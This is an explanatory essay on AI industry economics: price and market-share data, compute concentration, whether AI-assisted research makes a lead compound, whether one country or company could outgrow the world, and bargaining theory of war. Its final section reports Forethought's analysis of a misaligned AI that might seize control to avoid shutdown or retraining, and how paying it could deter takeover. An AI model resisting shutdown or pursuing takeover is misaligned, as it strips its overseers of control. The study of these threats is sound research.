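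As prices fall, customers use some of the savings to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price paid per token had hardly changed. The capability score of the typical token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a passage from the study's later journal version quoted in the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Du estimates that models that cost ten times as much to train have a price per token about 2.7 times as high. This is a correlation, and it measures prices instead of revenue, but it suggests that the premium for an expensive model is far from proportional to its training cost.

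Cutting prices doesn't bring in much extra revenue in the short run. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises usage by only slightly more than 10%. They compare cloud companies that offer the same model, so some of the extra usage comes from customers who switch supplier. Total demand for AI probably rises by less.

Customers' habits protect the leaders to some extent. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. Fradkin found that popular apps on OpenRouter use a mixture of models. The two findings can both be right, because OpenRouter makes switching especially easy and several people may use the same app with different models. Across the market as a whole, the lead changed often. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the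 largest share of OpenRouter usage at some point in 2025. None of these data cover people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly.

### Does user data lead to monopoly?

A popular model generates data that its developer can use to improve it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a model in which this feedback can turn a competitive market into a monopoly. Each developer's market share is proportional to

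K^θ e^(−p),

where K is the capability of its model and p is its price. They set θ to 2.5 and assume four developers. If prices are equal, a developer whose model is 10% more capable than the others gets 30% of the market, and one that is twice as capable gets 65%.

Near equality, a 1% lead in capability raises a developer's usage by θ(1 − 1/4), or about 1.9%, and eventually raises its stock of user data by the same percentage. If 1% more data raises capability by e%, the original lead produces a further lead of 1.9e%. When e is 0.1, each round of feedback adds less than a fifth as much as the one before, and the lead settles at about 1.2%. User data can lead to monopoly only if e exceeds 0.53, because each round then adds more than the last and even the smallest advantage keeps growing.

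Zhang and Zhang place the threshold elsewhere, claiming that monopoly emerges when developers extract data from usage quickly enough relative to the rate at which old data becomes useless. However, the long-run stock of data in their model is proportional to the first rate divided by the second, and substituting it into their condition cancels both rates. They also treat laggards' faster loss of value as stabilizing, although in their simulations it drives laggards further behind. The idea of a threshold is sound, but their derivation does not reliably show where it lies.

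Their parameters also favour monopoly. They assume that increasing compute and data by 1% each raises capability by 1.3%. They argue that a model's economic usefulness accelerates even though its loss falls more and more slowly, but the assumption needs evidence that the first effect outweighs the second. With equal amounts of compute and data, e is about 0.85 in their formula, well above 0.53. With a hundred times as much data for the same compute, e would fall to about 0.55, because data is less useful without the compute to learn from it.

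Actual returns to data diminish considerably. Under the Chinchilla law with an exponent of 0.35, each doubling of the training data removes only 22% of the remaining loss caused by limited data. That law describes the text used in initial training, and feedback from users may be more valuable per token. But Korinek and Vipra think user data isn't the main source of improvement. They cite a 2024 model by Joshua Gans in which learning from data favours the lagging firm if returns diminish quickly enough, because that firm learns more than the leader from the same batch of new data.

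In one of Zhang and Zhang's simulations, a developer permanently increases its research spending by half while its three rivals keep to their old plans. Within five years, the developer has nearly the whole market. This result depends on the rivals not responding. Zhang and Zhang's model also implies that if frontier capability grows by 10% a year, a leader that stops improving loses almost 30% of its AI model's value each year to obsolescence, in addition to the usual depreciation of its equipment.

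### Who controls the compute

The market for AI chips is much more concentrated than the market for AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips most developers use. Google DeepMind also has chips that Google designs. As they grew, OpenAI and Anthropic rented much of their compute from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have also invested in them and develop competing models.

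A cloud company in that position could charge a rival developer more or give priority to its own models. It could also favour its own model in products that customers already use, as Microsoft and Google can with office software. But common ownership may also lower prices, because a separate chip maker, cloud company and developer each add a profit margin that the customer pays, and one combined company may charge less. Developers can reduce their dependence by using several suppliers. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

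Rented compute can still be a fixed cost. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of this whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts guarantee a supply that rivals may struggle to find if demand keeps growing, but if demand falls, Anthropic has to cut prices to fill the capacity or pay for idle machines.

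### When inputs become more expensive

Returns on AI spending also diminish if developers drive up the price of chips, memory or electricity. Gui and Dai assume that the cost of building clean generating capacity grows as capacity to the power 1.34, based partly on the construction costs of large Chinese solar projects. Doubling the budget then buys only 68% more capacity, before counting any diminishing returns from using that electricity for AI.

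Rising compute prices may help smaller developers, depending on their contracts. Suppose one developer rents 80 units of compute and another rents 20, and the price per unit in dollars is a tenth of the total number of units rented, so each unit costs $10. Renting one more unit raises the price of every unit by 10 cents. Including the higher price of the units it already rents, an extra unit costs the smaller developer about $12 and the larger developer about $18, so rising prices discourage the larger developer more.

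If the larger developer has fixed the price of its 80 units in a long contract, one more unit costs it only about $10 and also raises its rival's bill by $2. Expensive inputs then favour the developer that secured its supply early or owns its chips and power stations. They may also deter new entrants, who have to pay the current price for everything.

Limited capacity can protect laggards in another way. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the cost of serving one more token rises sharply as a developer's computers fill up. The part of the price that reflects this congestion is five times as high at 90% of capacity as at 50%. A leader whose computers are nearly full has little reason to undercut its rivals, because it couldn't serve many of their customers.

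### Competition remedies

Korinek and Vipra discuss several ways to keep the market competitive. These measures affect different curves, and some could strengthen a leading developer as a side effect.

| Remedy | Curve it alters | How | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing | Resources to output | Laggards get more capability from the same compute | Weaker privacy and less reason to collect data |
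| Shared research or open-weight models | Resources to output | Laggards can copy methods instead of rediscovering them | Smaller reward for research, and possible safety risks |
| Equal access to chips and cloud services | Resources to output | Independent developers can buy compute on fair terms | Less reason for owners to build more |
| Common technical standards | Relative strength to winning | Customers switch in response to smaller differences | A leader with the best model may win more customers |
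| Merger control | Output to money | More rivals keep prices down | Companies can't save money by combining their training |

Data sharing helps most when extra data is valuable to a laggard and much less valuable to the leader. If returns to data have become very low for everybody, sharing will change little. If returns are high, sharing can prevent a monopoly from forming through the feedback from usage to quality. But sharing conflicts with privacy laws that restrict the transfer of personal data. Korinek and Vipra suggest public datasets, and rules that stop large companies from using data from one service to train models for another.

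Common standards are a more ambiguous remedy. Suppose model A is worth $10 more to customers than model B, but switching would cost B's customers $15. At equal prices, they stay with B. If a common standard removes the switching cost, they all move to A. This helps competition when A is a newcomer and B is an established product, but when A belongs to the market leader, it increases the leader's market share. Korinek and Vipra also mention services that offer several developers' models for one flat fee, which would give customers less reason to choose only one.

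Merger control has the clearest effect on prices. In the earlier example, competition from B keeps the price of A at about $20. If A's developer bought B's developer and shut down B, it could charge almost $100 for A. The combined company would need to train one model instead of two, but nothing would force it to pass the saving on to customers.

Ordinary merger review can miss some deals. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. This gave Microsoft much of what it would have gained by buying the company. Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to examine such arrangements, along with investments and exclusive cloud contracts. They also favour stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions in advance, because the buyer would still know the other company's trade secrets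 if a court later undid the merger.

Even with these remedies, training a frontier model from scratch would remain expensive, so the market may still have room for only a few developers if costs keep growing faster than sales. For that case, Korinek and Vipra look to the rules for electricity and other utilities. Under such rules, a dominant developer might have to serve all customers on similar terms, including companies that compete with its own products.

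## Whether AI-assisted research makes a lead compound

The lead among AI developers has changed hands often so far. That might stop once the leader's model can do much of the research for the next one, because the developer with the best AI would then also have the best researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects that a temporary lead could become durable in this way. Whether that happens depends on how much existing capability speeds up further progress.

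### The feedback exponent

Suppose a developer's capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^k,

where k is the *feedback exponent*. Two developers follow this equation separately. The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0.

| k | Time elapsed | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.10 | 2,203 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.83 | 4.2 |

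At k = 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 10% to less than 2%, even though the gap in units grows almost sixfold. At k = 1, both developers grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio between them never changes. At k = 2, the percentage growth rate rises with capability, so the leader's percentage advantage grows. The formula gives the leader infinite capability at time 0.91, which is impossible, so growth has to slow before then.

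In all three cases the follower takes the same path as the leader, with a constant delay of between 0.09 and 0.10 units of time. The size of the lead this delay gives depends on the speed of progress. A lag of four months, roughly that of the best open-weight models, amounts to a 26% lead if capability doubles once a year and a sixteenfold lead if it doubles every month. A lead in capability can therefore compound even if the lag in months stays constant.

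When k = 0.5, the ratio shrinks while the difference grows, so the leader could become more or less dominant depending on the kind of contest. If the chance of winning depends on the ratio, with a decisiveness of 1, the leader's chance falls from 52.4% to 50.4%. If it depends on the difference, and each unit of lead multiplies the leader's odds by 2.7, the leader's chance rises from 52.5% to 64%.

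### Where the exponent comes from

Two effects determine k. One is that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Using data from various industries, products and firms, it finds that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

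The other effect is that better AI supplies more research effort. Let R be research effort and suppose

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ.

If φ is below 1, the same research effort produces a smaller percentage gain as A rises, the pattern Bloom and colleagues found. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, though they don't add human researchers. If R is proportional to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(φ+λ), so k = φ + λ. The percentage growth rate then rises only if λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, if the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

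In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI systems that each write one research paper a month. Once the systems have written enough papers to double their own efficiency, the same hardware can run twice as many systems.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
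| Months | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

In the first case k is about 0.4 and progress slows down. In the second k is about 1.4, and the doublings get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into eight months. Machines do all the research in both cases, so the first is at odds with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

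### Estimates for software

Eth and Davidson summarise the balance with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals λ/(1 − φ), so r is above 1 exactly when k is. If λ is 1, then k = 2 − 1/r. They take their estimates of r from Epoch AI, which measured research effort in image recognition by the number of researchers in the field and made similar calculations for four other areas.

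| Field | r | Implied k | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 1.38 | 77% |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 | 61% |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. Its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4, so k could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.58. The estimate also measures training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips depends on how efficiently the model runs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. They consider the available measures of research inputs and outputs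 very poor. It is plausible but far from established that k is above 1.

Even a k below 1 could give the leader a large temporary advantage. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about thirtyfold in less than a year. A developer that automated its research six months before a rival might be more than eight times ahead when the rival did the same, although the ratio would shrink afterwards.

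### Experiments need compute

A common objection is that AI researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments. Research takes both thinking and computing, and a better algorithm adds only thinking. Whitfill and Wu therefore make research effort depend on both, and show that the result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. A high σ means that careful thought can replace many experiments. If φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8, compute and thinking have equal weight, and the amount of compute is fixed, the feedback exponent is eventually as follows:

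| Elasticity of substitution | Feedback exponent | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ | 1.2 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ/2 | 0.8 |
| Below 1 | φ | 0.4 |

If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee a company used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes. But researchers may need to run experiments on models close to the size of the best ones. When Whitfill and Wu counted compute in experiments of that size, their estimate was −0.10. A negative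 σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

The two results disagree because frontier models grew while compute got cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and frontier models need 100 times as much compute as before. A company responds by buying 100 times as much compute for each researcher. This is a strong response to the lower price, and σ is 2 when measured in raw compute. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, and each researcher has the same number of them as before, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

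Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also relied on guesswork for some of their wage data and the exact mix of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Under the second way of counting, this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also raise the standard that a frontier-sized experiment has to match. Small experiments are more promising. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full result, the same compute can run a thousand times as many useful tests. The bottleneck would loosen if AI researchers kept getting better at making such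 predictions.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They estimate that gaining one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index requires algorithms to be roughly 15% better. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually improves algorithms by 1%, because both have been growing about threefold a year. A one-point gain would then lead to another only if it raised research effort by about 15%.

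Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all, so a fourfold productivity gain works out at about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. Reaching 15% a point would have taken an almost twelvefold gain. They also think the fourfold figure is too high. If productivity had only doubled, each point would have added only 4%.

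However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those points would have added 15%.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers usually measure this by the growth in *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute that a given level of capability requires. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates, and the last column of the table shows their threshold recalculated for each one, with the other assumptions unchanged.

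| Growth in algorithmic efficiency each year | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training overall | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

At tenfold growth, even 9% a point would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore a rough first estimate, and the true result could easily be the opposite.

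The first two rows of the table point to another difficulty. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some improvements may help only with more training compute. In that case, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would gain less and less from further improvements. But developers have been building larger models every year, so they have had good reason to look for methods that suit large models. They might find different methods if compute stopped growing.

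Acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If two steps of training each use half the compute and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. AI may be much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can score each attempt, than at the harder-to-score work that most customers want. A developer could then extend its lead in research while gaining little in the market. Conversely, a lead could compound without AI doing any research, if better models earn more revenue and that revenue buys more chips.

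### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Most evidence about AI's role in research comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work and wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

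These are the company's own figures, based on internal records such as Slack messages. They also measure the share of work, which can rise a lot without research going much faster. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck.

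Suppose a project involves 80 hours of work that AI can do and 20 hours that only people can do. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 28, but no increase in speed can bring it below 20. If AI also learns to do half of the human part, the limit falls to 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a feedback loop in which better technology both increases the research AI can do with each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it concerns only whether AI can replace human thinking.

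A more independent measurement followed in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He added that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although METR expects that progress could accelerate further.

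Even a twofold acceleration in a year doesn't establish that k is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of frontier developers is growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. A developer with three times the resources could move faster without any help from AI. Outsiders also can't check how much each factor contributed, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster.

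Users' ratings don't yet show that AI-assisted research is strengthening any developer's lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481. With that gap, Anthropic's best model would win about 53% of its comparisons with OpenAI's. In November 2024, the top model beat the fourth developer's best 58% of the time. But ordinary users may not notice which model is better at research, and developers can use stronger models internally than any they have released.

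### Copying

The two developers in the first example never learn from each other, but real ones do. They read each other's papers, study each other's products and hire each other's staff, as Microsoft did with most of Inflection's. To include this, suppose k is 2 for both and the follower's capability B grows at the rate

dB/dt = B² + c(A − B),

where A is the leader's capability and c measures how quickly the follower copies. The leader's relative advantage, (A − B)/A, then grows at the percentage rate B − c. It shrinks while the follower's capability is below c, and widens after that. If c is 3 and the developers start at 1.1 and 1.0, the advantage falls by about half before it begins to grow again. At k = 1, by contrast, copying at any speed keeps shrinking it.

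So an accelerating leader eventually pulls ahead of a follower that copies at a fixed speed. The follower may speed up too, since its own AI can help it work out what the leader did. But automation could close off one of the usual ways that knowledge reaches competitors, because an AI researcher doesn't resign and join one, although a rival might steal a copy of it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

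Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to whole economies. Countries' output has mostly grown exponentially (k = 1), so a country eight times as large as another tends to stay about eight times as large. If AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more of them, which produces more output, and k may rise above 1. The largest economy would then widen its relative lead peacefully. Forethought describes the argument as speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to greatly accelerate growth.

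Size alone wouldn't be enough if the other countries traded with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need to start with more than half. Suppose k is 2 and one bloc begins with 60% of world output. By the time its economy has grown tenfold, the other bloc's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share is 86%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Forethought suggests, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, that a lead in AI might raise the United States' share alone to about 70%.

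No country can currently make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, and to make them alone, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch firm ASML knows. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But if economies later doubled every year or faster, a country could recover quickly, and might consider the loss small compared with lasting dominance. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

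Forethought finds the objection that competitors can copy the leader more convincing. OpenAI made similar models easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a chart of how performance rose with run-time compute. Competitors can train on the answers of any model that is for sale and take apart any robot or chip they can buy. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An AI system might direct German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Preventing this would mean blocking sales that make the leading country richer, so Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort. It thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

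Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow as it approached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. It could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while still far ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it can be captured only in space. A country with 90% of output that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its share of output after everyone had the same technology.

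A single company would have a harder task. It might automate its research first and then buy most of the world's AI chips, giving it nearly all of the world's machine thinking. But it would also need factories, robots and other physical capital, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of that. Starting with $1 trillion, the company would need about nine doublings to overtake the rest, which would take nine months at one doubling a month. Forethought's estimate for the period soon after AI can do all human work is closer to one doubling a year. Overtaking would then take more than eight and a half years even if nobody else's capital grew, and the company would have to keep its monopoly and stay free of government control throughout. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible because it expected AI to have improved well beyond the human level by then.

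## Sharing or fighting over resources

A country or company with a chance of controlling nearly everything can take that gamble or settle for a guaranteed share. Its choice depends on how much more the whole is worth to it than a part.

### How large a share is enough?

Let u(s) be the *utility*, or satisfaction, that a side gets from owning a share s of some resource, with u(0) = 0. If it has a chance q of winning everything in a fight and would otherwise end up with nothing, it will accept a peaceful share s as long as

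u(s) ≥ q·u(1).

Fighting usually destroys some of the prize. If it destroys a fraction d, the right-hand side becomes q·u(1 − d). The table shows what two equal rivals demand when each has an even chance of winning.

| Utility | Smallest share each accepts | Total for both | Total if fighting destroys 10% | Total if fighting destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 25% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
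| x (linear) | 50% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| x² (convex) | 71% | 141% | 127% | 85% |

A peaceful split can satisfy both rivals only if the smallest shares they would accept instead of fighting add up to no more than 100% of the prize. Suppose each rival has an even chance of winning the whole prize and gets a utility of x² from a share x. If fighting destroyed nothing, each would demand about 71% of the prize, so they couldn't agree on a split. They can agree only if fighting would destroy at least 29% of the prize.

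A weak rival with convex utility demands a much larger share of the resources than its chance of winning. Suppose one side has a 90% chance of winning, the other has 10%, and fighting destroys nothing. If both have a utility of x², they demand at least 95% and 32%, which add up to more than the whole, so they can't agree on a split. With √x they would accept 81% and 1%. Two equally strong rivals, one with √x and the other with x², can narrowly agree, because they would accept 25% and 71%, which add up to 96%.

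Two rivals with a utility of x² would do better to toss a coin for the whole prize than to fight over it, because the toss gives each the same chance of winning as a war would and destroys nothing. But once the coin has landed, the loser would rather fight than hand everything over.

### Why rivals fight despite the cost

*Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is about why wars keep happening even though they are costly. If utility is linear, each side is equally likely to win, and war would destroy 10% of the prize, both sides prefer any split between 45–55 and 55–45 to fighting. Fearon argues that essentially two things can stop rational leaders from agreeing on such a split: private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, and an inability to commit to keeping the agreement.

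Private information is one reason two sides may fail to agree on a split. Suppose each side has secret weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 60%. Each then demands 54% of the resources, and the two demands add up to 108%. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each would gain by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

The other obstacle is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose two equal rivals share land that yields 100 a year for ten years, and war would cut the yield to 90 a year. From next year, one side will have an 80% chance of winning a war. It can then insist on at least 72 a year, which leaves at most 28 for its rival. Even if the declining side got the whole yield this year, it would collect at most 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 over the ten years. Fighting now would give it 450 on average. The rising side would promise its rival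 50 a year to avoid a war, but would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

Robert Powell developed this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make peaceful bargaining fail. He also argued that a prize nobody can divide isn't a separate cause of war, because the rivals could draw lots for it. The obstacle is that nobody can enforce the result, which is also true of the coin toss between rivals with convex utility.

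A concession can shift the balance of power. Suppose each side's strength is its share of the land, and they fight a ratio contest with a decisiveness of 3. If each has half the land, fighting would yield each side 45% of it on average, less than it already has. If one side gives up ten percentage points, its rival has 60% of the land and a 77% chance of winning, so fighting would yield the rival 69% on average. The rival can now demand more, and each further concession makes it stronger. Giving up only two points from an even split would be safe, because the rival would still expect less from fighting than it already had.

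Fearon gives the example of Finland, which the Soviet Union invaded in 1939 after the Finns refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. They feared that he would use the advantage to press for more.

The lecture notes *The Causes of War* also count what rivals spend on arms to keep the peace. If two equal rivals each get 50 a year but must spend 15 of it on arms to deter the other, peace is worth 35 to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of ending up with 90 and no enemy to arm against, so war is worth 45 on average.

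### Motives that resemble convex utility

A side can refuse half of a resource without having convex utility. Suppose a company can turn a share x of the resource into x² units of output, and values every unit equally. It will also demand 71%, because half the resource would produce only a quarter as much as the whole. But two such companies could pool the resource and split the output equally. If fighting would destroy 10% of the resource, each company would expect 0.405 units from an even fight, compared with 0.5 from pooling. Pooling offers no such gain when production is linear and the owners' utility is convex.

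A side may instead want only to rank first. Suppose being ahead of its rival is worth 1, a tie is worth ½ and being behind is worth nothing. An even split is then worth the same as an even chance of victory, and a war that destroys 90% of the resources takes away nothing that either side cares about. Such a side might give up 10 units of its own resources to destroy 20 of its rival's, whereas a side with convex utility would do so only if this improved its chances in a later fight. *The puzzle of war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a taste for risk alongside honour and hatred as preferences that can make war a rational choice.

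Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, gives a general reason to expect concave utility. An agent does the most valuable things first, so extra resources go to less valuable projects. But Yass thinks AI training might produce convex agents if trainers increase the reward for small late improvements to keep a system from settling for its early gains.

An extreme convex agent would be dangerous to live beside. If its utility doubled with each extra unit of resources, it would risk everything on a one-in-80-billion chance of gaining 37 more units, because 37 doublings multiply utility by about 137 billion. A reader of Yass's post replied that such an agent is also easy to buy off, because it would surrender everything for slightly better odds in a lottery. Both sides would have to trust each other to honour the result. Convex agents also tend to gamble their resources away, like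 the investor who bets everything on every coin toss.

Concave and convex agents can gain from trading with each other. In one of Yass's stories, two friends have an equal chance of receiving 10 gold coins each or 40 each. Suppose one has a utility of √x and the other x². They agree that the convex friend will hand over his 10 coins if they receive 10 each, and get 10 extra coins from the concave friend if they receive 40 each. The concave friend then ends up with 20 or 30 coins, and the convex friend with none or 50. For the concave friend, the deal raises the value of the gamble from that of a guaranteed 22.5 coins to that of a guaranteed 24.7. For the convex friend, the equivalent guaranteed payment rises from 29.2 coins to 35.4.

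### Do companies and states avoid risk?

Managers often turn down gambles that would make money on average. In 1988 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, reported how much risk the executives of three large companies would take. By his figures, a company with $10 billion in sales would barely accept an even chance of gaining $640 million or losing $320 million. This is a clearly concave attitude to risk, although three companies are a small sample.

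In a 2012 McKinsey survey, managers considered a $100 million investment that might return $400 million or nothing. It would break even on average with a 75% chance of loss, but the typical respondent would accept only about an 18% chance. The answer was almost the same for a $10 million investment. If the managers were cautious because a large company's utility is concave, their caution should have nearly disappeared at the smaller scale. They may have worried more about being blamed for a failure than about the company's wealth.

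Debt can give a company's owners an incentive to take risks. Suppose a company owes 100 and its assets are worth 90. If it closes now, its owners get nothing. If it gambles its assets on a coin toss that leaves them worth either 50 or 130, the owners get either 0 or 30, because they don't have to cover any shortfall. They favour the gamble even if their utility is linear or mildly concave. So enormous spending by a company doesn't prove that its owners have convex utility.

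The evidence on states is just as mixed. In 2010 Norway and Russia divided a disputed part of the Barents Sea roughly in half. Concave utility would explain this, but so would linear utility if fighting caused any losses. Leaders who are losing a war sometimes take larger risks. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's rulers fought on in the First World War partly because they expected to lose power after even a modest defeat. Their personal losses were limited, like those of the owners of an indebted company. In both cases, the organisation's apparent attitude to risk may be that of the people who run it.

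### Paying an AI to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies this reasoning to a *misaligned* AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI may try to take over the world because its developers would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. The developers could instead pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money on its own goals, within limits. But suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay. If its utility were linear in its share of the universe, it would cooperate only if promised at least 98%. If its utility were the square root of its share, it would still need at least 96%.

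Forethought therefore recommends a utility that levels off much sooner:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and a larger α means more aversion to risk. However much the AI owns, its utility never exceeds 1. If p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful takeover, a payment of x is enough when p(1 − e^(−αx)) > q, which means

x > (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance of takeover | Chance of payment | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Payment needed, α = 0.000001 |
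|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $0.81 million |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | $2.4 million |
| 99% | 98% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

The first row is Forethought's main example. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million the same as about $1,000 a day. If the AI's work is extremely valuable, even the higher wage could be affordable. With the lower α, the AI is almost indifferent to risk when stakes are small. It values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000, but it would give up a 50% chance of getting the universe for a likely payment of a few million dollars.

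Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because the agent makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. Saving its wages therefore wouldn't make the AI more willing to take risks, and trainers could judge its choices without knowing how much it already had.

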